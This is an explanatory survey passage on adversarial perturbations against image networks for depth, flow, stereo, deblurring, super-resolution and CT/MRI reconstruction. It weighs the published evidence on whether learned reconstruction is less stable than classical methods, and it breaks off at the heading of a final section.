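A single photograph is compatible with many different scenes, since a small object nearby can look like a large one far away. A network that estimates depth from one image must therefore rely on what it learned from other scenes. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) searched for perturbations that make such a network return a depth map of the attacker's choice, and used them to explore what the networks had learned.

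Stereo networks have much better evidence of depth than single-image networks because they compare two images from cameras a known distance apart. They estimate disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the images. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so halving the estimated disparity doubles the estimated depth. Where a surface is visible in both images and has enough texture, the images alone determine its disparity. In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) therefore expected perturbations to have little effect in such regions, and were surprised to find that they could still cause wrong estimates there.

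A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5 per cent. The table gives the percentage of wrong pixels on KITTI under FGSM and a 40-step version of it, with ε on the 0–1 scale.

| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.002 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 40 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.27 | 38.11 | 97.33 | 100 |
| DeepPruner | 1.15 | 5.93 | 59.86 | 100 |
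| AANet | 1.33 | 4.18 | 42.09 | about 87 |

Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect. At the smallest limit, about half a brightness level, the errors were mostly in areas with little texture, such as sky. The larger limit also produced errors in textured regions, although the outlines of cars and people often remained recognizable at the wrong depth.

DeepPruner and AANet explicitly compare features from the two images, whereas PSMNet stacks them and leaves the matching to learned filters. Wong and colleagues think this difference explains why PSMNet was the most fragile, but the three networks differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible guess. When transferred to PSMNet, perturbations from the 40-step attack on AANet produced an error rate of 48 per cent, whereas those made for PSMNet produced only 8 per cent on AANet.

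### Restoring photographs

Super-resolution networks produce a detailed image from a coarse one. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that leading networks of the time were highly vulnerable to barely noticeable changes in the coarse image, which badly damaged the enlarged one. They also studied the transfer of attacks between networks, universal perturbations and attacks that aim for a chosen output.

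*On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) describes several studies that extended the work to other restoration tasks. Yan and colleagues attacked denoising networks with perturbations that average to zero, so the overall brightness does not change. Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller attacked deblurring networks with and without knowledge of the blur.

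Agnihotri and colleagues tested deblurring on GoPro, a set of photographs with realistic motion blur. They attacked Restormer, a transformer, and two simplified descendants of it, Baseline and NAFNet. They used PGD to maximise the mean squared error, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. The table shows the PSNR in decibels.

| Network | Clean | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
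| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.41 | 9.04 | 7.58 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 10.27 | 8.66 | 5.95 |

Under attack, NAFNet scored slightly below 6.02 decibels, the minimum that a plain mid-grey rectangle would score against any photograph, since mid-grey is never more than half the brightness range from a pixel's true value. Restormer lost 24 decibels, which means that its squared error grew about 275-fold. Its root-mean-square error per pixel value rose from 0.025 to about 0.42, so it must have amplified the perturbation, which was at most 0.031, by a factor of roughly twelve or more.

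CosPGD, which gives less weight to pixels that are already badly wrong, gave almost the same results as plain PGD on Restormer and Baseline. This weighting mattered in segmentation because the summed loss was a poor measure of the number of wrong pixels. In restoration, plain PGD already maximises squared error, which is the quantity PSNR is computed from.

The number of attack steps still matters. Agnihotri and colleagues tested an intermediate design between Baseline and NAFNet with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. After one step it looked the most robust of the three, at 25.14 decibels, but after five steps it fell to 8.56, compared with 16.99 for Baseline and 18.46 for NAFNet. Replacing the intermediate design's smooth activation function with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, raised its five-step score to 21.58. But the ReLU version's images were blurry, so some of its stability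 may come from doing less deblurring.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to stability

NAFNet had the best PSNR on clean photographs and the worst under the strongest attack, and RAFT and GMA showed a similar pattern in optical flow. But better performance on clean images did not always come with greater fragility. NAFNet beat Baseline at the smaller perturbation budget, and among the stereo networks the least accurate was also the most fragile.

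*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on optical flow, testing 57 trained models on three datasets with nine attacks and 23 kinds of image corruption. It consistently found that methods with leading accuracy on standard benchmarks lacked reliability. This means that accuracy does not bring stability, which is a weaker claim than a trade-off, where greater accuracy would reduce stability.

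*DispBench* (2025) tests stereo networks under both adversarial attacks and common image corruptions. *RobustSpring* (2025), which covers flow and stereo, uses only corruptions that are not optimised against any particular network, so a network can score well on it and still fail severely under PGD. Tests that do optimise the perturbation may still be too weak. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacks flow networks with ten PGD steps on the first frame only, and in segmentation ten steps often missed much of the damage.

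### Fragility without a boundary at the output

Faint perturbations could erase the motion a network estimated from a video or turn a photograph it was restoring into coloured grids, so a network can be fragile without a decision boundary at its output.

Some of these networks may still contain something similar to a boundary. To estimate flow or disparity, a network has to match points in one image to points in the other. When two candidates match almost equally well, a slight change can make the network select the wrong one, and the estimated shift then changes by many pixels. The striped patch works by creating such near-ties. This explanation also fits textureless regions, but it fits textured regions less well, because the correct match there should be clearly better than the alternatives. The stereo results in textured regions are therefore the best evidence here that training itself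 can introduce instability.

Deblurring has a different source of instability, as it involves no choice between matches. If motion blur weakens a fine pattern to a tenth of its strength, any method that fully restores the pattern, including a classical deblurring filter, must multiply it by ten, and it will do the same to a perturbation with that pattern. Restormer's twelvefold amplification could therefore be partly a consequence of producing sharp images. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked only networks, so their experiment can't show how much of the damage a classical method would have avoided while producing equally sharp images.

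## The view that learned image reconstruction is unstable

Several research groups hold that deep learning makes image reconstruction unstable even when the problem has a stable solution. Their main evidence is that networks produce false images from slightly perturbed scans that a classical method reconstructs correctly. The attacks on deblurring networks had not included a comparison with a classical method.

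### Lesions that vanish from CT scans

Concerns about instability arose early in computed tomography (CT). A CT scanner normally rotates its X-ray source through at least half a turn, but other equipment sometimes blocks part of the rotation. Limited-angle tomography reconstructs the image from the remaining views, but classical methods produce streaks and distorted outlines. In *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*, Huang, Würfl and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network that removes these streaks might also remove a lesion.

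They trained a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and expands it again, on 221 slices from 17 patients, using simulated scans that covered only 120 degrees. They then tested it on another patient's scan, to which they had added an artificial lesion with a radius of 3 mm. With noise-free data, the network removed most of the streaks and showed the lesion clearly, but it also produced a false cavity.

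The group then added Poisson noise, the random variation in how many X-ray photons reach the detector. In the reconstructed image, the lesion almost disappeared and the patient's skin was displaced by up to 1 cm, yet the image looked free of artefacts. After they retrained the network on noisy data, the lesion was visible again, though somewhat blurred.

Finally, they searched for a perturbation that would make the network return the image without the lesion. They gave a small patch around the lesion 100 times the weight of other areas, both in the error and in the penalty on the perturbation's size. The penalty stopped the search from erasing the lesion from the input. After 32 steps, the lesion was still visible in the input but missing from the output. It was also missing from the output of the network retrained on noise, so training on random noise did not protect against a perturbation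 found by search.

This experiment did not include a classical method for comparison, and a 120-degree scan leaves much of the image undetermined. The group attributed the shifted skin to the missing data. They thought adversarial perturbations were unlikely in real scans but concluded that learned reconstruction would not be ready for clinical use until researchers had studied these perturbations further.

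Huang, Preuhs and colleagues (2020) later showed that learned CT reconstruction could produce false lesions as well as miss real ones. *Limited Angle Tomography*, Huang's summary of this research, describes a remedy that uses the network's image only to fill in what the scanner did not measure. A classical iterative method then fits the reconstruction to the measured data. In 120-degree scans, this reduced the root mean square error by more than 10 per cent without noise and more than 24 per cent with noise, compared with a method based on the U-Net alone.

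### Turning the classifier attack into a reconstruction attack

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six networks for MRI and CT and concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods.

They started from the search for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label. The most direct equivalent for reconstruction is

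minimise ‖r‖ subject to ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ ≥ d

Here f is the network, y = Ax are the measurements of the image x, r is a change to the image, and d is the damage the attacker wants. This problem has no solution if no perturbation can cause that much damage. Antun and colleagues therefore maximised the damage and subtracted a penalty for large perturbations:

maximise ½‖f(y + Ar) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

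The reference image p is either the network's clean reconstruction, f(y), or the true image, x. The perturbation r was usually added to the image rather than the measurements, so that a reader could compare x with x + r and judge what a good reconstruction should look like.

Their search uses gradient ascent with momentum. Each step combines the current gradient with 0.9 times the previous step, so the search speeds up in directions that keep increasing the objective. Backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the measurements, and the adjoint of A converts it into a gradient with respect to the pixels. For CT, the group replaced the adjoint with filtered back-projection, a standard CT reconstruction formula, because the search was hard to tune with the adjoint.

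The penalty λ does not cap the size of the perturbation r. Suppose that p = f(y) and the network responds linearly, stretching r by a factor s. The objective is then ½(s² − λ)‖r‖², which grows with the perturbation whenever s exceeds √λ. For the Deep MRI network, λ was 0.001 and this threshold was about 0.03, so the penalty did little to limit the perturbation, whose size depended mainly on when the group stopped the search. For Med 50, a CT network, λ was 20 and the threshold was about 4.5.

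Because the sizes were not fixed in advance, the test can show that a network is fragile but can't rank networks fairly. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that the test can never be unique and recommend running it with different parameters. When they changed p for one network, AUTOMAP, the artefacts looked substantially different. Antun and colleagues also published their code and proposed the test as a tool for researchers and for regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

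### The six networks

The networks covered two kinds of scan and a wide range of sampling rates. For MRI, the table gives the share of the full set of Fourier samples that each network used.

| Network | Scan | Training images | Measurements used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, one coil | Brains | 60% |
| DAGAN | MRI, one coil | Brains | 20% |
| Deep MRI | MRI, one coil | Hearts | 33% |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15 coils | Knees | 15% |
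| Ell 50 | CT | Artificial ellipses | 50 of 1,000 views |
| Med 50 | CT | Patients' scans | 50 of 1,000 views |

AUTOMAP maps the measurements directly to the image, while the other five start from a crude classical reconstruction. Deep MRI alternates between small networks and steps that put the measured Fourier coefficients back into the image. MRI-VN unrolls ten steps of a classical algorithm. Ell 50 and Med 50 differ only in their training images.

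The original developers trained four of the networks. Antun and colleagues trained DAGAN and MRI-VN themselves, following the developers' instructions or code. They used only 15 per cent of the samples for MRI-VN, whereas its developers had used 25 and 33 per cent, so the harder task may partly explain its results.

The group tested the networks with tiny perturbations, with small visible details added to the image, and with more measurements than in training:

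| Network | Tiny perturbation | Added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Severe distortion | Recovered | Design does not allow it |
| DAGAN | Not reported | Heavily blurred | Worse |
| Deep MRI | Severe distortion | Recovered | Better |
| MRI-VN | Substantial artefacts | Partly degraded | No further gain |
| Ell 50 | Not reported | All lost | Much worse |
| Med 50 | Severe artefacts, but less unstable than the other three | Not reported | Worse |

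### Tiny perturbations

For Deep MRI, Antun and colleagues stopped the search after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps to get three perturbations of increasing size. All three were nearly invisible in the original image. The largest made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable, which a doctor would notice. The group worries more about the smallest, because it produced a plausible false structure that might lead to a wrong diagnosis.

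Deep MRI's last step replaces the reconstruction's Fourier coefficients with the measured values wherever the scanner took measurements, so a perturbation can change those coefficients only by as much as it changes the data. The large artefacts must therefore consist almost entirely of coefficients that the scanner did not measure, which means they lie almost entirely in the kernel of A. Theorems about the kernel later led to a rival explanation of the instability.

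The attack on AUTOMAP perturbed the measurements directly. Antun and colleagues had added a small heart shape to a brain scan, and as the perturbation grew, the heart faded from the reconstruction and then disappeared. Both the perturbations and the damaged reconstructions looked like ordinary noise, which is common in MRI, so a doctor might not realise that the image was unreliable.

For MRI-VN and Med 50, they ran the search until it converged, and barely visible perturbations again produced misleading artefacts. They note that inverting the CT measurements is inherently less stable than inverting a Fourier transform, yet Med 50 was less fragile than the three MRI networks.

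The published evidence consists mainly of pictures, with one image per network, so it doesn't show how many scans would fail or how strongly each network amplifies a perturbation of a given size.

Antun and colleagues tested whether the damage required an exact perturbation. They took the smallest perturbation they had found for Deep MRI and added random noise with a quarter of its norm, and the same artefact appeared. They argued that harmful perturbations therefore fill a region around the one they found, so the probability of encountering one is above zero. In the 2019 preprint they had written that such failures "may or may not be rare", but in the 2020 version they wrote that the failures are not necessarily rare.

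The argument that failures have a nonzero probability is correct but weak. If a reconstruction map is continuous, every failure has similar failures close to it, but these may all be very unlikely. The noise experiment also shows that the region of failures is not extremely narrow, but random noise has only a small component in any particular direction, so it would rarely cancel a perturbation found by search. Antun and colleagues accept that estimating the probability may be very difficult, because real perturbations combine noise with patient movement, anatomical differences and equipment faults.

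### Card symbols, letters and extra measurements

A method that withstands tiny perturbations could still miss a small tumour. To test for this, the group added card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" to images and checked whether the reconstruction f(A(x + r)) showed them. They reasoned that a network that recovered these fine details would probably recover others of the same size.

Ell 50 lost every symbol and letter. Antun and colleagues concede that this may not be surprising, since the network had seen only ellipses in training. DAGAN blurred the details heavily, and MRI-VN degraded them about as much as other fine detail. Deep MRI recovered all of them, even with 25 per cent of the samples instead of the 33 per cent used in training. AUTOMAP also recovered the heart shape without a perturbation. Neither Deep MRI nor AUTOMAP had seen symbols in training, so unfamiliarity alone does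 not explain the other networks' failures.

The symbol test measures whether a network responds too little to a change in the image, whereas instability usually means that it responds too much. A network is stable to tiny perturbations if its output barely changes, but it recovers a symbol only if its output changes as much as the image did. This may explain why the group found that networks highly stable to one kind of change tended to be highly unstable to the other.

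The last test gave the networks more measurements than they had received in training. A classical method normally improves with more data, and some MRI scanners let the user choose how many samples to collect for each scan. A network trained at 25 per cent sampling should do at least as well at 35 per cent. The group measured PSNR at different sampling rates on 10 to 30 images per network. They could not include AUTOMAP because it accepts only a fixed number of measurements.

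Only Deep MRI kept improving as it received more measurements. MRI-VN levelled off, DAGAN and Med 50 got worse, and Ell 50 declined most steeply. Ell 50 and Med 50 learn to estimate the errors in a crude reconstruction and subtract them, so with extra views they may subtract streaks that are no longer there. Deep MRI was trained on many different sampling patterns and puts every measured coefficient directly into its output, which probably explains why it benefited. Antun and colleagues concluded that a hospital might need hundreds of networks to cover every combination of image size, sampling rate and sampling pattern.

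### The classical method as a control

Some failures would be unavoidable if the measurements contained too little information for a stable reconstruction. To rule this out, Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed measurements to a classical method based on sparse regularisation. This method uses wavelets for the 15-coil MRI scans, and for CT and single-coil MRI it combines total variation with shearlets, which are similar to wavelets but also represent direction.

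The classical method reconstructed the perturbed scans without the networks' artefacts and preserved the heart shape that faded from AUTOMAP's reconstruction. The group used it to show that stable reconstruction was possible for the same problem, and so attributed the artefacts to the networks. They did not use it to compare image quality, and on clean scans the better method varied from case to case.

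Antun and colleagues call the result paradoxical because reconstruction from Fourier samples, unlike classification, can be both stable and accurate. They describe the two problems as "totally unrelated", yet networks were fragile in both. The networks also failed for both Fourier measurements and CT projections, which are mathematically quite different, so the group suspected that the instability may not depend on the type of scan.

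The control shows that reconstruction was still possible under these particular perturbations. It is weaker evidence that classical methods are more stable in general because, as critics later objected, nobody had searched for the perturbations that would most damage the classical method.

Antun and colleagues wrote that large statistical tests might show that harmful artefacts are infrequent, but that each network would need its own tests because different networks failed in different ways. They considered the problem hard to fix, but did not conclude that hospitals should avoid deep learning.

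### Drawing a false line in an MRI scan

The attacks by Antun and colleagues damage the reconstruction in whatever way the search finds. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, instead chose a false detail in advance. They took a network's reconstruction F(z) from raw data z, drew a short white line in its centre, and searched for a perturbation that would make the network draw the line itself:

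minimise ‖m ⊙ (F(z + δ) − t)‖² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖² / ‖1 − m‖₁

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10⁻⁶

Here t is the reconstruction with the line, the mask m is 1 in the region around the line and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is the mean squared error in the marked region, and the second penalises changes elsewhere. Dividing by the number of pixels gives the small region as much weight as the rest of the image. The search takes 150 steps of size 10⁻⁷, using only the sign of each slope, and perturbs only the real parts of the complex measurements.

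The group attacked two pretrained networks, a U-Net and the end-to-end VarNet (a successor to MRI-VN), on knee and brain scans from the public fastMRI dataset. The table gives average PSNR in decibels. Input PSNR compares the images that a plain inverse Fourier transform produces from the clean and perturbed data. Output PSNR compares the network's two reconstructions.

| Network | Scans | Input PSNR | Output PSNR |
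|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, one coil | 55.60 | 34.24 |
| U-Net | Knee, several coils | 50.35 | 28.48 |
| U-Net | Brain, several coils | 61.72 | 26.00 |
| VarNet | Knee, several coils | 50.69 | 31.70 |
| VarNet | Brain, several coils | 60.10 | 41.72 |

The reconstructions therefore differed much more than the inputs did. Buğday and colleagues also saw distortions far outside the marked region, including nonexistent brain grooves and changes to the shape of the knee joint. They considered these distortions biologically plausible, but this was their own judgement of selected successful attacks.

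The attack seems to have worked better in some cases than in others. An output PSNR of 41.72 decibels corresponds to the error from turning about seven black pixels white in a 320-by-320 image, so the line was probably faint in many of VarNet's brain scans. Buğday and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted details may not always be very visible.

### How small is a budget of 10⁻⁶?

This budget of 10⁻⁶ applies to raw MRI measurements, which are on a different scale from image brightness. The paper that introduced the dataset, *fastMRI* (2018), describes files that store the largest value of each target volume separately, which suggests that the scale varies between scans. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 10⁻⁶ would be about one four-thousandth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

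Buğday and colleagues do not state the scale of their measurements, but their results allow a rough estimate. The perturbation changed the input images by about 1 to 2 per cent of their root mean square value. A Fourier transform preserves relative lengths, so the same percentage applies to the measurements. The measurements must then have a root mean square value of about 0.0001 or less, and the budget is at least 1 to 2 per cent of that value. Most of the energy in an MRI scan lies in a few low-frequency measurements. Many high-frequency measurements are much weaker, and the perturbation could be as large as some of them.

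Buğday and colleagues report that the objective was usually about 10⁻⁸ or less and took this as a sign of success, but the scale also affects how to read that value. For single-coil knee scans, the input PSNR implies a peak image value of at most about 0.0006. If the reconstructions are on the same scale, an average error of 0.0001, a sixth of the peak, gives a squared error of 10⁻⁸. A low objective is therefore weak evidence that the line appeared as intended.

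The printed pseudocode raises another doubt, because it restricts the real parts of the perturbed measurements to values between 0 and 1. Raw MRI data contain many negative values, and setting them to zero would change the data far more than the perturbation budget allows. The restriction may be only a mistake in the printed version.

### Why standard scores miss the line

When Buğday and colleagues compared a perturbed reconstruction with a clean one, they found a difference in PSNR. A hospital has no clean version, so they tested whether a classical reconstruction could take its place. For both clean and perturbed data, they reconstructed each scan with the network and with TV minimisation, using the same data for each method, and compared the two images using PSNR, SSIM and normalised root mean squared error.

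The scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost entirely, so no threshold could separate them reliably. SSIM for the U-Net's brain scans was a partial exception. The overlap is unsurprising, because a network and TV minimisation produce somewhat different images even from clean data, and a short line adds little to a score averaged over the whole image. Comparing the two images region by region might still work.

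Buğday and colleagues called for detectors with mathematical guarantees rather than training a network to detect the perturbations, because attackers have repeatedly adapted to such networks. They also concluded that noise alone could easily cause hallucinations. However, they had searched for their perturbations, and in earlier experiments on classifiers and stereo networks, random noise of the same size did far less damage.

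## The view that learned reconstruction is as stable as classical methods

Antun and colleagues tested a classical method only on perturbations they had made for networks. Two other groups soon searched for perturbations that damage classical methods too, and neither found the networks more fragile.

### The same attack on both sides

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks using common techniques, such as adding random noise to the training data, but no special defence against attack. They tested reconstruction from Fourier coefficients (as in MRI), sums along lines (as in CT) and Gaussian measurements (randomly weighted sums of all the pixels). They also used real knee scans from the fastMRI dataset. The 2023 journal version reports the same main finding.

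The attacker's problem is

maximise ‖R(Ax + e) − x‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η

where x is the true image, R the reconstruction map, e the perturbation of the measurements and η the budget. Unlike the penalty that Antun and colleagues used, a fixed budget lets an experimenter compare two methods at the same noise level.

Genzel and colleagues presented their results as noise-to-error curves, which plot the error relative to the true image against the size of the perturbation relative to the measurements. Each method has one curve for random noise and another for perturbations found by search. The height of a curve at zero noise is the method's ordinary error, and its slope shows how fast the error grows with noise.

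Comparing two methods at one noise level can mislead, because their error curves may cross. Suppose method P has an error of 2 per cent on clean data and gains 3 points for every 1 per cent of noise, while method Q starts at 6 per cent and gains 1 point. At 1 per cent noise, P is better, with an error of 5 per cent against 7. At 2 per cent noise their errors are equal, and at 4 per cent P has an error of 14 per cent against Q's 10. P is more accurate at low noise but less stable. Networks are usually more accurate than TV minimisation on clean data, so they start with an advantage when the error is measured from the true image.

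### Attacking total variation minimisation

An attacker needs the gradient of the output with respect to the measurements. Standard software can compute this gradient for a network, but total variation (TV) minimisation has no formula to differentiate, because its output is defined as whatever image minimises the objective.

Genzel and colleagues got around this by unrolling the solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM repeats three operations: it fits the image to the data, shrinks small differences between neighbouring pixels towards zero, and updates a record of how far the first two results disagree. Each operation is simple enough to differentiate, so a fixed number of repetitions written out one after another behaves like a network with that many layers, and the attacker can compute gradients through it in the usual way.

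In a one-pixel example, a scanner measures the pixel x as y = 0.5x, so the exact reconstruction is 2y, and a change in y moves it by twice as much. The solver starts at zero and runs gradient descent on half the squared misfit with a step size of 1, so each step replaces x with 0.75x + 0.5y. The sensitivity to y is 0.5 after one step, 0.875 after two and about 1.89 after ten, and it approaches 2. An attacker who unrolls too few steps will therefore underestimate how sensitive the method is.

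An underestimate of that kind would favour TV minimisation. If the search missed the worst perturbation for TV, then TV is less stable than it looks, and a network that matched it under attack is still no worse. A weak search against the networks would be a more serious problem for Genzel and colleagues' conclusion. In segmentation, several networks had looked robust until someone attacked them with a better loss or more steps.

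TV minimisation is also provably robust, which is why Genzel and colleagues chose it as a reference. Given enough suitable measurements of an image with few edges, the error is at most a constant times the noise, plus a term for how far the image departs from having few edges. The constant may be large, and a real scan may not meet the conditions, but where they hold, no attack can exceed the limit. Experiments on a network, by contrast, give only the worst error found so far.

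### Resilient networks and shared artefacts

The networks proved resilient to both random noise and perturbations found by search. In one comparison with TV minimisation, Genzel and colleagues reported the "superior robustness of the learned reconstruction schemes". This is a stronger claim than that networks are no worse, and it contradicts the conclusion of Antun and colleagues.

Genzel and colleagues also tested total variation (TV) minimisation on perturbations made for a network. The network's artefacts appeared in the TV image too, whereas in the earlier version of this test the classical image had stayed free of them.

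An artefact that appears in both learned and classical reconstructions suggests that the cause lies in the measurements. If a perturbation moves the data towards what the scanner would have recorded from a body with some extra structure, any method that fits the data closely will tend to reconstruct that structure, whether or not it has been trained. The artefacts in the Deep MRI network were different because they lay almost entirely in the kernel of the measurement operator, which contains the image components that the measurements don't detect and the network has to fill in.

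The two results are therefore compatible, because a perturbation can exploit either the data or the way the network fills in what is missing. Which one a search finds probably depends on the network, the sampling pattern and the budget. A classical method that shares one set of artefacts with a network may not share all of the network's failures.

### Why random noise does so much less harm

The error curves are higher for perturbations found by search than for random noise of the same size. A linear method with no learned parts has such a gap too, so the gap alone isn't enough to conclude that reconstruction networks are fragile, even though it was one of the first signs of fragility in classifiers.

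If a forward operator A has 100 singular values, 99 equal to 1 and the last equal to 0.1, the scanner records 99 of the image's components at full strength and the last at a tenth of its strength. The inverse of A recovers the image by multiplying that last component by ten and leaving the others unchanged.

The worst perturbation of length 1 lies entirely along the weak component, and the inverse stretches it to length 10. Random noise of length 1 is spread over all 100 components, each of which has a mean square of 0.01. After inversion, the mean squared length is

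99 × 0.01 × 1² + 0.01 × 10² = 0.99 + 1 = 1.99

and its square root is about 1.41. Worst-case noise grows tenfold and random noise by only about 1.4, so the gap is a factor of seven.

The gap widens with the number of components. With 100,000 components, only one of them weak, random noise would grow by about 0.05 per cent, while the worst perturbation would still grow tenfold. A developer who tested only with random noise would have no warning of the weak component.

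Regularisation reduces the gap but does not close it. The simplest form of Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squared length of the image, and replaces the factor 1/s for a singular value s with s/(s² + α). With α = 0.01, the weak component is multiplied by 5 instead of 10, which halves the worst case. Random noise now grows by about 1.1, so the gap is a factor of about 4.5. But the method recovers only half of the weak component, even when the data are perfect. A small lesion lying along that component would appear at half its true contrast.

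Any method that recovers weakly measured detail should therefore have larger errors under worst-case noise than under random noise. To show that a network is unusually fragile, an experimenter would have to find that its worst-case error is larger than that of a classical method that recovers the same detail equally well.

### A readable digit with the wrong label

Genzel and colleagues also looked at what happens when a classifier follows the reconstruction. They reconstructed handwritten digits from incomplete measurements and passed the resulting images to a network that named the digit. The attacker then perturbed the measurements to change the name:

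maximise L(C(R(Ax + e)), t) subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η

C is the classifier, t is the correct digit and L is the classifier's loss. The attack fooled the classifier, but a person could still read the reconstructed digit. This happened whichever reconstruction method preceded the classifier, so replacing a network with TV minimisation did not protect the classifier.

An accurate reconstruction could hardly have protected the classifier. Suppose a faint pattern r, added to an image of a 3, makes the classifier label it an 8. The attacker can change the measurements by Ar, the same change the pattern would cause if it were really in the image. A method that recovers faint detail will therefore recover r as well and pass it to the classifier. Only a method that blurs r away, or happens to distort it, would block the attack, and it would also lose real details of the same kind.

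In the experiment, software that reads scans automatically may give a wrong diagnosis after a small perturbation even though the reconstruction is nearly perfect. A hospital could easily confuse this with a failure of the reconstruction. Antun and colleagues saw a paradox in the fragility of two unrelated kinds of task, and the experiment weakens it because the classifier is fragile while the reconstruction it receives is not.

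Readability is a lenient standard, however. A person can recognise a digit despite considerable damage because its strokes are few and thick, but the same damage could hide a lesion of a few pixels.

### Four methods, each with its own perturbation

The second group worked with scans closer to clinical practice. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, took ten randomly chosen knee images from fastMRI, recorded with 15 receiver coils, and kept about a quarter of the measurements. They compared four reconstruction methods:

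| Method | Training | How it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Trained on pairs of scans and images | Cleans up a crude reconstruction |
| VarNet | Trained on pairs of scans and images | Alternates learned steps with steps that fit the data |
| ConvDecoder | None | Fits the weights of a new network to each scan |
| ℓ1 minimisation | None, apart from tuning | Seeks an image with few large wavelet coefficients |

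ConvDecoder works because some networks produce natural-looking images more easily than noise, even before training. Including it helps separate the effect of training from the effect of using a network at all.

For the two trained networks, the group used PGD with a fixed ℓ2 budget, after finding the penalty that Antun and colleagues used difficult to tune for a perturbation of a given size. The other two methods solve an optimisation problem for every scan, so their gradients are hard to compute. One could estimate a gradient by changing each measured value slightly and reconstructing again, but at the average size of these scans that would take about 1.7 million reconstructions per attack step.

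Darestani and colleagues avoided both this and unrolling by searching for the image and the perturbation together. For ℓ1 minimisation they minimised

½‖Ax − (Ax* + z)‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − x*‖²

over both x and z, while keeping the perturbation z within its budget. x* is the true image, H computes wavelet coefficients, and λ and β are weights. The first two terms are the ordinary objective of the classical method, and the last rewards distance from the truth. The search therefore looks for a wrong image that is sparse and whose measurements nearly match the real ones. The group then discarded this image, ran the normal reconstruction on the perturbed measurements and recorded the damage.

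They tested perturbations of up to 8 per cent of the length of the measurements. If an image's root mean square brightness is a quarter of its maximum, 8 per cent of that brightness is about five levels on the 0–255 scale. They tested every perturbation on all four methods, not just the one it was made for.

All four methods lost accuracy under perturbations made for them. A perturbation made for the U-Net had a relatively mild effect on ℓ1 minimisation, as Antun and colleagues would have predicted. But a perturbation made for ℓ1 minimisation degraded it significantly and had only a mild effect on the U-Net. Attacks on versions of ℓ1 minimisation that used Fourier or cosine coefficients instead of wavelets had a similar effect.

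A perturbation designed against only one of two methods can make the other look more stable, even when their worst cases are equally bad. For example, one linear method might multiply the first component of the measurements by 10 and the second by 1, while another does the reverse. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 for the first method changes that method's output by 1 but the second method's output by only 0.1. The second method therefore looks ten times as stable, though the first would look ten times as stable if the perturbation were designed against the second.

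In the published curves, ConvDecoder looked slightly more robust than the U-Net and ℓ1 minimisation, which both looked slightly more robust than VarNet. Darestani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking because none of the searches is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so the curves may show the true worst case for some methods but not others. They note that the same limitation applies to the experiments of Antun and colleagues and of Genzel and colleagues.

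The two methods were attacked differently, which makes ranking them even less reliable. PGD follows the trained network's gradient, whereas the joint search only approximates what the classical method will do. The search may therefore have missed worse perturbations for ℓ1 minimisation, which would again make the classical method look better than it is. Ten images of one kind of knee scan are also too few to show how often either method would fail. The experiment does show that the classical method's resistance to perturbations made for networks was not evidence that it resists perturbations in general.

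The group also tested the concern that networks erase small details. They compared the four methods on 22 knee images containing small, marked abnormalities, measuring the squared error only inside the marked regions. VarNet recovered the abnormalities most accurately, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and ℓ1 minimisation, the same order as for overall image quality. In a separate test, they moved a bright square of 3 by 3 pixels across an image and found that the regions with poor reconstruction depended on the method. VarNet and ℓ1 minimisation both did worse in dark regions. A low squared error doesn't guarantee that a radiologist would notice an abnormality, but these results don't support the idea that the classical method is safer for fine detail.

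### Classical instability with several coils

*On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) left trained networks out of its experiment. Small perturbations caused large instabilities in both multi-coil compressed sensing and parallel imaging, a classical method that hospitals use to shorten scans. The paper objects that earlier warnings about deep learning were based mainly on single-coil scans, which it calls impractical, although Antun and colleagues had included one network for 15 coils.

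Parallel imaging makes the source of such an instability easy to see. When a scanner skips measurements at regular intervals, distant pixels fold on top of each other, and each coil records a different mixture of them because it is more sensitive to nearby tissue. Suppose two coils record

m₁ = x₁ + 0.8x₂ and m₂ = 0.8x₁ + x₂

The method solves these two equations to separate the pixels. If both readings rise by 1, each pixel rises by only about 0.56, but if the first reading rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the first pixel rises by 5 and the second falls by 5. The coils' sensitivities are so similar that the difference between the pixels is hard to measure, and the method has to amplify it. The method involves no training, and the amplification grows as the coils become more alike.

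### An open disagreement

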